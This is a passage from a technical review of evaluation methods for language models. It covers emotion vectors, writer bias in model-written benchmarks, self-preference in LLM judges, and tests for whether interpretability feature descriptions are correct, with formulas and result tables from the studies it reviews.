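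The vectors were also less specific than their labels. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 most active passages, which is reasonable for near-synonyms. But 16 vectors related to fear had only 72 distinct peaks among 320 top passages, and Hollowell describes the group as behaving like "a single racing-heart detector". Stories that must convey fear through bodily reactions could easily produce such a detector. Human-written passages about racing hearts would also activate it, so the check on natural text would confirm the label "afraid" without showing how narrow the vector was.

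Another of Hollowell's results looks stronger than it is. On 723 of the most active documents, he measured how closely each pair of vectors rose and fell together from token to token. These correlations agreed very well with the vectors' cosine similarities, at r = 0.907. He takes this as a check that the arrangement isn't just an artefact of Claude's stories. But two similar directions will tend to be active together whatever they represent. If activations x varied equally in every direction, then for any two vectors v and w

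correlation(v·x, w·x) = cosine(v, w)

Real activations don't vary equally in every direction, so the agreement isn't completely automatic. To find out how much of it concerns emotion, someone would have to repeat the comparison with directions that have the same cosines but no connection to emotion.

### Directions from human-written comments

Researchers can avoid the question of whether a model's writing shaped the emotion directions by building them from text that people wrote. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues used 7,417 GoEmotions comments to build directions for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 3 billion parameters). They then removed these directions from the models' activations and measured how much worse the models became at classifying text as positive or negative.

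Removing any large part of the activations could harm a model, so the researchers compared removing the emotion directions with removing random directions, and adjusted the strength so that both removals changed the activations by about the same amount. On tweets, removing the emotion directions lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and the larger model's by 1.10 points more. On sentences from film reviews, the differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

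The result on tweets is modest evidence that emotion directions can affect a model's answers even when they are derived from text that no language model wrote. It doesn't confirm the individual emotion labels, because the task depends only on whether a text is positive or negative. Khan and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory and say it does not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

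It also doesn't show whether comments and stories lead to the same vectors. As a direct test, Hollowell proposes having people, or a second language model, write stories to the same design, then building the vectors again in the same subject model and comparing them with those from Claude's stories. The existing hints conflict. Van der Ben and colleagues found that arousal depends on the writer, while Hollowell cites work by Aishwarya Maheswaran and Maunendra Sankar Desarkar in which emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. If the vectors from people's stories closely matched Claude's and had the same steering effects, there would be much less reason to limit the findings to emotion as Claude writes it.

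## Does a benchmark favour the model that wrote it?

People who build benchmarks for comparing language models face a similar problem, and they have measured it more directly. Model-written questions are cheap to produce, and the model that wrote them is often among those tested. *Writer bias* is the advantage a model gains on a benchmark it wrote. It can be large enough to change which model ranks first, but several studies have found little or none.

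### Writing the texts and judging the translations

A model could favour itself by writing texts that it happens to translate well, or by judging its own translations too generously. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two effects in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 on translating Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo into English, using 200 texts per language.

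All three models translated every text, and the researchers ranked the translations of each one, with 1 as the best rank. A model's bias is its average rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks, so a negative number means that it favours itself. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, Claude's average rank was 1.123 on its own benchmark, 1.564 on Gemini's and 1.782 on GPT-4.1's:

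bias = 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782)/2 = −0.550

Each of the three models came first on its own benchmark.

Xu and colleagues measured the effect of writing alone by scoring the translations with MetricX-QE, a translation metric unrelated to the three models. They measured the effect of judging alone by having the models judge translations of human-written texts.

| What the model did | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
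|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judged the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because both writing and judging produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models. But only Claude's figures look like one bias added to another, since for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more bias than doing both. The researchers caution that the judging results aren't directly comparable with the others, because they come from different texts.

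The measure also depends on the other models' benchmarks being fair. Suppose three models translate equally well, so each has an average rank of 2 on a fair benchmark. Gemini's benchmark favours Gemini, giving it 1.6 and the other two models 2.2. The other two benchmarks are fair, but GPT-4.1's measured bias is still 2 − (2.2 + 2)/2 = −0.1. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure relative self-preference, not distance from the truth.

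### The role of uniform style

Xu and colleagues blame the writing bias mainly on repetitive text. They asked the models for texts with different topics, lengths and styles, but in Bemba and Aymara each model's texts still resembled one another more than they resembled other models' texts. On a score for shared character sequences, GPT-4.1's Bemba texts averaged 37.8 when compared with one another and about 32 when compared with those of each of the other models.

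The worst failure was heavy repetition, which appeared in 22 per cent of Gemini's texts. In one Aymara passage about mobile phones, Gemini wrote the same word dozens of times, then translated the passage into a normal English paragraph about the uses of phones. Gemini was somewhat better than the other models at repairing its own repetitive passages in translation. In Bemba, the repetition remained in 81 per cent of Gemini's translations of such passages, compared with 87 per cent of GPT-4.1's and 95 per cent of Claude's.

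The researchers tested whether uniformity causes the bias by comparing the 50 most similar and the 50 least similar of each model's 200 texts. With the separate metric as judge, the more varied texts reduced the bias from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and from −0.205 to 0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the judging, variety made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

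The bias was much smaller for translation from English, in which all three models write varied text. Xu and colleagues report the same pattern for open-ended questions, but their figures show it only for Gemini and Claude. Gemini's bias was −0.385 on questions in Bemba and −0.018 on questions in English, and Claude's was −0.180 and 0.005. GPT-4.1's hardly changed, from −0.218 in Bemba to −0.205 in English.

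### A human-written benchmark as the yardstick

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, compared each model's results on its own benchmark with its results on one that people had written and labelled. Benchmarks differ in difficulty, so they first calculated the model's relative standing, R, on each:

R = the model's accuracy / the average accuracy of a set of reference models

bias = R on the model's own benchmark − R on the human benchmark

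Suppose a model scores 84 per cent on its own benchmark, where the reference models average 70 per cent, and 66 per cent on the human benchmark, where they average 60 per cent. Its relative standing is 1.20 on the first and 1.10 on the second, so its bias is 0.10. Its accuracy is 18 points higher on its own benchmark, but much of that gap comes from easier questions, which also raise the other models' scores.

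Across seven models, the average bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. Some models had a negative bias on nearly all the models' benchmarks, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to the human benchmark being in those models' training data. If the model in the example had memorised enough human-written questions to raise its standing on the human benchmark from 1.10 to 1.20, its measured bias would be zero.

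Yuan and colleagues then looked for the sources of the bias. To isolate the effect of language style, they had each model reword human-written questions and kept the human answers. To test the choice of subject matter, they used the model's own questions but had o3-mini, an OpenAI model, reword and answer them instead of people. To test the effect of wrong answers, they kept the human questions and used the model's own answers as the answer key.

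| Source of bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Language style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Choice of subject matter | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |

The three add up to more than the total bias, so they probably overlap, but wrong answers are clearly the largest. If a model writes a question and gives the answer as B when it is really C, it may well choose B again when it takes the test. It then gets a point for its mistake, and a rival that correctly answers C is marked wrong.

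To address these sources, the writers pooled their topic lists, reworded one another's questions, and looked at other models' answers before finalising their own answer keys. Yuan and colleagues also combined questions from several writers into one benchmark, at first weighting the writers equally and then giving less weight to those whose results disagreed with the combined results.

| Benchmark | Mathematics | Language understanding | Common sense |
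|---|---|---|---|
| One writer, no remedy | 0.121 | 0.080 | 0.110 |
| Shared topics | 0.118 | 0.075 | 0.106 |
| Rewording by other models | 0.107 | 0.076 | 0.111 |
| Revised answer keys | 0.111 | 0.058 | 0.102 |
| All three remedies | 0.100 | 0.052 | 0.093 |
| All three, several writers combined equally | 0.022 | 0.008 | 0.018 |
| All three, several writers weighted | 0.014 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Revising the keys removed only a small part of the bias, although wrong answers were its main source. The writer still made the final decision, and the share of correct keys rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 per cent.

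Most of the reduction in bias came from combining questions written by different models, and much of that reduction is simple dilution. With three writers, each model writes only a third of the questions, so a bias of 0.10 should fall to about 0.03. Yuan and colleagues report 0.031. Each model may still have its full advantage on the questions it wrote. The combined benchmark did agree better with the human benchmark. In mathematics, the correlation between their results rose from 0.79 to 0.94 with the full method.

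### Higher scores and changed rankings

A benchmark can exaggerate every system's score and still rank the systems correctly. In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) examined both scores and rankings in a test of search engines. People wrote 51 of the test's 82 queries, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Both human experts and GPT-4 labelled how relevant each retrieved passage was to its query.

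The absolute scores changed a lot. NDCG and MAP measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a system puts relevant passages near the top. In a regression, using labels from GPT-4 instead of people raised NDCG by 0.207 and MAP by 0.069, before adjustments for the type of system and query. With human labels, using queries written by GPT-4 raised NDCG by 0.059 and MAP by 0.030. These scores would overstate how well the systems serve real users.

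The rankings changed less. Rahmani and colleagues found moderate to high agreement between system rankings on the human test and on the versions with model-written queries or labels. GPT-4's labels gave GPT-based systems an extra 0.032 on MAP but no clear advantage on NDCG. Plots of the results suggest that GPT-4's queries also favoured those systems, but the regression had no term for this effect, so it can't measure how much of the advantage came from the queries.

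A bias is also more likely to change a ranking when the competitors are close in quality. In Xu and colleagues' study, each of the three models ranked itself first, but all three gave the same order for three weaker open models, which differed more in quality.

### Results that found little or no advantage

*ROLECONFLICTBENCH* (Shin, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports no advantage for GPT-4.1, which wrote its stories. In each story, a person has to choose between two roles, such as father and judge. The score measures how far a model departs from always choosing the more urgent role, so lower is better. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a second set of stories as a check, and four models ranked in the same order on both sets.

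| Model tested | GPT-4.1's stories | Gemini 2.5 Flash's stories | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.06 | 66.25 | −5.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.26 | 73.49 | +0.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 76.53 | 75.49 | −1.04 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 80.41 | 79.31 | −1.10 |

The unchanged ranking is weak evidence, because Gemini 2.5 Flash already came first on GPT-4.1's stories and couldn't move higher. On its own stories, its score improved by 5.8 points, while the other models' scores changed by about 1 point or less.

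A better check combines the two writers' results so that a difference in difficulty cancels out. Let s(A, B) be model A's score on text by model B, with higher scores better. Then

own-text advantage = ½ × [s(A, A) − s(A, B) + s(B, B) − s(B, A)]

Text from B that is harder for both models raises the first difference and lowers the second by the same amount. For the two writers in Shin and colleagues' study, the advantage is ½ × (0.23 + 5.81), or about 3 points, after reversing the sign because lower is better. Almost all of it comes from Gemini. The same calculation gives roughly zero for the two smaller models from the same families, so there is no sign that sharing a family with the writer helped.

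Many studies report only how much better a model does on its own questions than on other models' questions, which mixes bias with differences in question difficulty. In *OenoBench* (Khudov, 2026), models from five families wrote questions about wine from facts with a recorded source. Anthropic's models scored 9 to 10 points higher on Claude's questions than on the rest, OpenAI's showed no difference, and Google's scored 6 to 10 points lower on Gemini's questions. Gemini's questions were harder for every model. Claude's questions were easier only for Anthropic's models, so that gap is better evidence of bias.

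*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026) controlled for subject matter by having Qwen-Plus and Claude Opus 5.5 each write 300 questions from the same 100 source texts. GPT-6-sol, which belongs to neither writer's family, scored 89.0 per cent on Qwen's questions and 84.3 per cent on Claude's. The gap could be chance. If it is real, it reflects difficulty rather than favouritism, and any estimate of Qwen's advantage on its own questions would have to allow for it. Models from a writer's family may also score well because they are good at the task in general. In *MultivationBench* (2026), models from the writers' families did better overall, but had no reliable extra advantage on the model-written tasks.

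An average near zero can hide large effects on particular models. On the tool-use tasks in *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), models scored an average of 0.5 points higher on tasks from their own family, but individual gaps ranged from −19.0 to 28.2 points. One model, glm-5.1, scored 71.9 on its family's tasks and 46.4 on the rest. Removing its family's tasks would bring it level with the model ranked below it. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) also found that the gap between a model's own family and others depended on the set of questions.

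A benchmark should avoid the largest source of bias that Yuan and colleagues found if software determines the right answers. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version numbers, two existing programs supplied the answers, and no model did significantly better on questions written by its own model family. But there were only 60 questions from each family, and a 10-point gap for GPT-4.1 was not significant.

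Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AutoCodeBench*, offer weaker evidence for calling the bias in their programming benchmark "minimal". DeepSeek models wrote the solutions, test inputs and problems, and software ran the solutions to get the expected outputs. The researchers then removed easy problems and had DeepSeek-R1 reject faulty ones, tracking five models' scores through these steps. Rejecting the faulty problems raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 7.5 points, but it also raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 7.0 and o3's by 6.8.

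This is a fair check on the filtering, but DeepSeek models had written the problems at every stage, so it can't detect an advantage present from the start. Running the code also doesn't guarantee a correct answer key, because the expected output is whatever the model's own solution produces. Human annotators judged 87.6 per cent of the problems they checked to be valid.

### What carries over to interpretability

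A benchmark compares rival models, whereas an interpretability test usually scores one feature or its description, so no model gains an advantage over a rival by writing the test. The situation is closer to a model taking its own benchmark when the subject model writes the text that tests its own features, or when the explainer and the test writer come from the same model family.

A subject model's features may respond more clearly to test text the model wrote itself than to text written by others. Researchers have measured something like this only for emotion vectors, where the two-by-two comparison of story writers showed no consistent benefit from a model reading its own stories. That comparison measured how the vectors are arranged, not whether any feature's description was right. Feng and colleagues also varied who wrote the prompts for their persona vectors, but no writer in that experiment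 came from the same family as the subject model.

The second arrangement could be more of a problem. An explainer may use "grief" as shorthand for bereavement, and a test writer from the same family may be more likely than another model to read it that way. The test writer's sentences would then activate a bereavement feature more often, and the vague description would get a higher score. Nobody seems to have published a test that varies the explainer and the test writer separately. Boggust and colleagues found higher clarity scores when they replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o, but they replaced it in both roles at once.

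Errors in the answer key were the largest source of bias in Yuan and colleagues' study. They should matter less in a generation test, because the score comes from the subject model's activations. The problem returns when a language model supplies the answer key, as in Meng and colleagues' comparison with Neuronpedia's descriptions.

The problem of uniform style applies more directly to interpretability tests. Most of these tests are in English, where Xu and colleagues found less repetition, but a narrow prompt can make English text repetitive too. For example, Claude's stories about "surprised" characters repeat slack jaws and open mouths. Using several test writers would dilute the habits of each one but would not remove the habits they share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) suggests that models choosing between texts can share a preference for model-written ones without any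 detectable extra preference for their own.

How much this bias matters depends on the claim being tested. If two SAEs are scored with the same explainer and test writer, and the bias raises both scores equally, their ranking does not change. But a claim that a particular feature represents grief depends on the score itself, which the bias would inflate. Comparisons between explainers are the most vulnerable, because the test writer may belong to the same model family as one of them.

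The formula for own-text advantage would also work for explainers. Suppose explainers A and B describe the same features, and models A and B each write test text from both sets of descriptions. On A's text, A's descriptions have an average clarity of 0.70 and B's have 0.62. On B's text, both average 0.60. The advantage is ½ × [(0.70 − 0.60) + (0.60 − 0.62)], or 0.04. A researcher who used only A's text would wrongly conclude that A was clearly the better explainer. An advantage of zero would be evidence against favouritism, but it wouldn't show that the descriptions were right, since both models could share the same mistaken association.

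## Do language-model judges favour their own text?

A model acting as a judge can also favour itself, whoever wrote the test. This *self-preference* is a tendency to rate its own text above equally good text from others. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng reported that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. This finding made self-recognition a popular explanation for self-preference.

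The main difficulty in measuring this bias is establishing that the answers being compared are equally good. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 per cent of comparisons, its answer may be the better one 70 per cent of the time. Researchers have tried to control for quality in several ways, and their estimates of the bias differ widely.

### Gold judges

Chen, Wang and colleagues took the most direct route, as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond the Surface*. They compared each judge's verdicts with "gold" verdicts, which came from a vote among GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. None of the judges under test belonged to those families. The DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is

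DBG = share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick it

Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answers over Llama 3.1 70B's in 52.3 per cent of comparisons, less often than the gold judges, who picked Qwen's answers in 54.5 per cent. The difference gives Qwen a DBG score of −2.2 points, so it did not favour its own text by this measure. Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0 per cent of comparisons, so comparing the two models alone would have suggested that Qwen slightly favoured its own text.

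The gold judges are also language models, so the method depends on the accuracy of their verdicts. On 100 instructions, they agreed with human annotators about which answer was better 74 per cent of the time.

Small models had by far the highest DBG scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 scored 41.7 points with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 with 14 billion. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are less biased. But a judge too weak to tell the answers apart will pick its own about half the time, and if its answers nearly always lose, guessing alone gives it a DBG score of almost 50.

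### Someone else's mistake

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a baseline for this problem. They looked only at questions on which the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior, so that a vote for it was undeserved. They then replaced that answer with an inferior answer from another model and asked the judge again:

excess = P(judge votes for its own inferior answer) − P(judge votes for another model's inferior answer)

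Both probabilities come from comparisons with the same better answer. If a judge errs only because the question is hard, it should make the same mistake in both cases, so the excess should be zero.

Roytburg and colleagues applied the baseline to four earlier studies, including Chen and colleagues'. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, which Chen and colleagues used for the scores above.

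| Size of the judge (parameters) | Vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was choosing at random, and its apparent self-preference disappears. The larger judges cast fewer undeserved votes, but a larger share of those votes was specific to their own answers. So the two studies differ on which models to worry about. DBG also averages over all questions, so undeserved votes for a judge's worse answers can cancel missing votes for its better ones. For example, if a judge's answers are better on half the questions, and it gets a fifth of the verdicts wrong in each half, its DBG score is zero.

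Across all the experiments, only 10.4 per cent of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The excess was still not trivial in some cases. For example, on the multiple-choice test MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers 23.3 points more often than for other models' wrong answers.

A judge that answered B may vote for B again because it still rates B as correct, not because it favours its own text. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by keeping only replacement answers that made the same mistake as the judge, and got consistent though noisier results. A harder problem is that two inferior answers may not be equally inferior, particularly in tasks such as summarising, where the label "inferior" itself comes from a language model.

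### The same answer, different judges

Another way to deal with quality is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without knowing who had written them. For each answer,

bias = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the judge that wrote it

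First place is rank 1, so a positive number means the judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges did. All eight judges had a positive bias, averaging 1.22 places out of a possible seven. Four of them appear below, with average ranks calculated from how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor's.

| Model | Rank from itself | Rank from the other seven | Bias |
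|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5's bias looks moderate here, but it is close to the largest possible. The other judges already placed its answers about second, so it could move them up by only about one place. Rankings slightly exaggerate the bias, because a judge that moves its own answer up pushes other models' answers down. If all eight judges moved their own answers up equally, this effect would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

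The formula removes the effect of answer quality, but not the effect of differences in what judges prefer. The same training may have taught GPT-5.6 Sol both to write a certain kind of medical answer and to rate that kind highly. It would then rank its own answers highly without favouring them for being its own, and those rankings might be correct. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so their results can't show which judges were closest to expert opinion.

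*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark of judges in several languages, adds human labels to this kind of comparison. It measures how much more often a judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The human labels account for quality, and the unrelated judges account for preferences that language models share, such as for long answers. The difference was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model.

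Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found bias in both directions. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers from 20 other models out of 10, and kept pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.25. Each model judged pairs that contained its own answer, once in each order. Its bias is

β = share of pairs in which it picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for an arbitrarily chosen answer in pairs by other models

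LongCat-Flash-Chat, an open model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1 per cent of pairs against a baseline of 43.4 per cent, so β was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3 per cent against a baseline of 42.2 per cent, for a β of −0.229. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three had a β close to zero.

The baseline can't remove general preferences for a style, at least as Yang and colleagues' formula defines it, although they say it does. It counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the target, so it equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. This corrects for judges whose verdicts depend on the order. But if LongCat favours a chatty tone and writes in one, all of that preference stays in β.

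### Judges from the same family

Most researchers know better than to let a model grade its own work, and use a relative instead. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether this helps. They used four families of open models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and no judge saw its own answers. A family's preference is

support for its answers from the judge in the family − average support from the other three judges

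where support is the share of comparisons won, with half a point if the judge's verdict changed when the answers swapped places. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 per cent support and the others gave them 42.1 per cent, a difference of 7.6 points. The average over the families was 6.7 points, and the range was 3.4 to 8.4.

A more obvious measure would compare how the Yi judge treats Yi's answers with how it treats the other families' answers. By that measure, Yi's preference is −0.4 points and Qwen's is 16.0, mainly because Yi's answers were the weakest and Qwen's the strongest. Across the four families, this measure had a 0.95 correlation with answer quality.

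Awuni and colleagues also had people compare some of the answers without telling them the source. In a regression on 248 comparisons for which two annotators agreed, adding the human verdict changed the same-family coefficient only from 0.370 to 0.382, so differences in quality that people could see don't explain the preference. However, the annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the comparisons they were given, so finer differences could remain.

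### Names, labels and rubrics

Hiding the author's name, the natural precaution, seems to do very little. In the medical study, the average bias was 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown on the same 200 questions, so the judges evidently didn't need the names to favour their own answers.

Other labels can strongly affect ratings. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked judges to rate sets of 20 story ingredients that a model had picked from a list of 200 sentences, so no model had written any of the text. They told the judges that each set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of which was true. The "own" label raised the average rating by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the "other" label. The true source of the selection made no significant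 difference (0.02 points).

A repeat of the experiment used research proposals written by the models and rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall rating by 0.20 but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12, so it doesn't make judges more lenient on every criterion.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look. A judge can pick itself out of a list of eight model names only if it can recognise its own name and version, and it may not be able to. A name also carries a reputation. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work by Muskan Saraf and colleagues in which the label "Claude" raised scores from all three judges tested.

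Rubrics haven't solved the problem either. The medical judges had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for 100 questions, the bias was practically unchanged at 1.26 places. They also cite José Pombal and colleagues' finding that self-preference persists with yes-or-no criteria that are meant to be fully objective. Yang and colleagues, however, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5 per cent by making biased judges choose the better answer separately on each of five criteria and then take a majority vote.

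### Recognition, familiarity or style

The main evidence that self-recognition causes self-preference is the correlation between the two that Panickssery and his co-authors found, but the judges in their data may not have been favouring their own text. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the experiment on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for their own inferior summaries about half the time, and for other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often, though some of those may have been better than the judges' own. Chae and colleagues' study shows that a judge responds to labels saying that work is its own, but not that it can recognise its own work without them.

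A simpler explanation is familiarity, meaning that a judge might favour any text it can easily predict. Perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. A perplexity of 4 is equivalent, on average, to choosing among four equally likely options at each token. Koki Wataoka and colleagues reported in 2024 that judges rate low-perplexity answers more highly than people do. In Awuni and colleagues' study, answers from the judge's family had a perplexity of about 2, compared with about 4 for answers from other families. Accounting for this difference reduced the same-family coefficient by 61 per cent, from 0.299 to 0.116.

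That is the best quantitative evidence for any of the explanations, though Awuni and colleagues do not call it causal. An answer's agreement with what the judge would have written may explain both its predictability and its high rating. A causal test would have to change how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

Chae and colleagues argue against familiarity because their judges showed no reliable self-preference when the selections had no labels. The ten judges together appeared to prefer their own selections by 0.18 points, but this fell to 0.003 after the researchers removed two judges whose ratings varied little, with at least 81 per cent on two adjacent scores for every criterion. This seems a weak test of familiarity, because every selection drew its sentences from the same list and only the combination could be more familiar to the judge that had chosen it.

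Style is the third possible explanation. When Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points and that of the 70B model from 3.3 to 1.4. Rewriting both answers also makes them more equally predictable, so the experiment can't separate the effect of style from that of familiarity. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of similarity in style and meaning did not predict a judge's support, but their measure does not include habits such as bullet points and hedging, which are among the easier ways to tell one model's writing from another's.

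### Judges of features and steered text

In interpretability, a judge may assess a description that it wrote itself, though it seldom chooses between its own text and another model's. In Kim, Lee and colleagues' *DECODE* (2026), a system that helps people find bad feature descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B judges descriptions written by itself, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses GPT-5.1 to write the descriptions and a related model, GPT-5 mini, to check them on 100 new examples.

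A search found no measurements of self-preference in interpretability scores. Some studies come close to having the necessary data. Van der Ben and colleagues compared descriptions by Gemini Flash and GPT-4o mini, but Gemini Flash did all the judging, so higher scores for its own descriptions could reflect either self-preference or better descriptions. If GPT-4o mini had also judged them, the researchers could have compared the two judges' scores for the same descriptions, as the medical study did with answers.

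Kim and colleagues acknowledge the risk and argue that their scores reduce it, because the judge has to classify examples instead of rating quality. For detection and fuzzing, this argument is good, though limited. The feature's activations determine the right answers, so a judge's preference for a description doesn't raise the score. A judge that answers "yes" to every snippet has a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

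A related judge could still score higher by interpreting the description the way the explainer used it. Suppose an explainer writes "belt" for the "under one's belt" feature, and half of the test snippets contain the idiom while the other half mention ordinary belts. A judge from the same family that links the word to the idiom might accept 90 per cent of the idioms and 10 per cent of the ordinary belts, for a score of 0.9. A judge that interprets the word literally would accept 90 per cent of both and score 0.5. The description did help the first judge to predict the feature, but that judge's score would overstate how much a human reader would learn from the word "belt", and a comparison between explainers would favour the one related to the judge.

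The danger is greater when the judge gives an opinion. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), a single prompt asks GPT-4o to read a feature's most activating texts, describe the feature and score how interpretable it is. Having just found a pattern, GPT-4o might well score the feature as if the pattern were there, which would raise the score. The researchers took the right precaution by checking GPT-4o's annotations against people's. The danger for FADE's purity score is somewhere in between, because a generous judge can raise or lower the score, depending on how strongly the feature activates on the extra texts the judge counts as matches.

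In steering experiments, this bias could make scores too high or too low. If the judge is the subject model or a related model, a preference for familiar text would raise the scores of ordinary, fluent answers. Strong steering makes a model write text it would not normally write, and the judge might mark that text down for relevance or fluency even where people would not. The close agreement between people and judges in Feng and colleagues' persona study is not evidence about this bias, because those judges came from different model families than the subject model.

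The connection between judge and text is less obvious in AxBench, where GPT-4o mini judges the steered answers and also wrote examples used to build several of the vectors. Such a vector may make Gemma write a little more like GPT-4o mini, and the judge could then give its answers higher scores for the resemblance. An SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label would lack this advantage, because its direction comes from Gemma's activations on ordinary text. Any such bias would therefore understate how well SAE features steer compared with vectors built from the judge's own writing. Rescoring the same answers with a judge from an unrelated model family would show whether the gap changes.

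## How can a test be built to expose a wrong description?

A test can expose a wrong description only if it includes texts for which the wrong and right descriptions lead to different predictions. If the candidates are "grief" and "funeral words", those are texts that express grief without using funeral words, or unemotional texts that do use them. Both kinds may be rare in a corpus, but a language model can write them on request. Using a judge from an unrelated model family removes one source of bias, but it won't expose the wrong description without such texts.

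Ordinary model-written sentences are enough to show that a description names the wrong topic, as He and colleagues did with the web development description. But these sentences rarely separate a concept from the words that usually accompany it.

### Reasoning features and their trigger words

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seem to detect reasoning. Earlier researchers found such features by looking for higher activations on step-by-step solutions than on other text. But step-by-step solutions often contain phrases such as "wait" and "let us consider", so a feature that responds only to those phrases would pass this comparison.

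Ma and colleagues set three criteria for a reasoning feature. It must be much more active on reasoning than on other text. It must not respond to other text merely because that text contains phrases common in reasoning. And it must stay active when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the logic.

For each model and layer, they picked the 100 features that best separated reasoning from text in the Pile, measured by Cohen's d:

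d = (average activation on one group − average on the other) / pooled standard deviation

They then took 500 ordinary texts of 64 tokens and inserted a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated the feature. In the simplest version they added three tokens, about 5 per cent of the text. They compared the altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, tried eight ways of inserting the tokens, and classified each feature by the largest effect.

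The table gives the range over the 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. The third column gives the chance that a randomly chosen altered text has a higher activation than a randomly chosen unaltered one, assuming that activations follow a bell curve.

| Classification | Cohen's d | Chance that the altered text is higher | Share of the 100 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% or more | 23–66% |
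| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64–71% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56–64% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | below 0.2, or not significant | below 56% | 10–55% |

Adding the first three rows gives the main result, that 45 to 90 per cent of the candidates responded to inserted tokens. In eight further experiments, the range was 43 to 96 per cent.

The headline figure includes features with very small effects. At an effect size (d) of 0.2, the altered text has the higher activation 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. A real reasoning feature could easily respond that much to the word "therefore", because the word is some evidence of an argument. In the two Gemma 2 models, no more than 8 per cent of the features were fully token-driven, and most of the rest of the headline figure came from features with weak effects.

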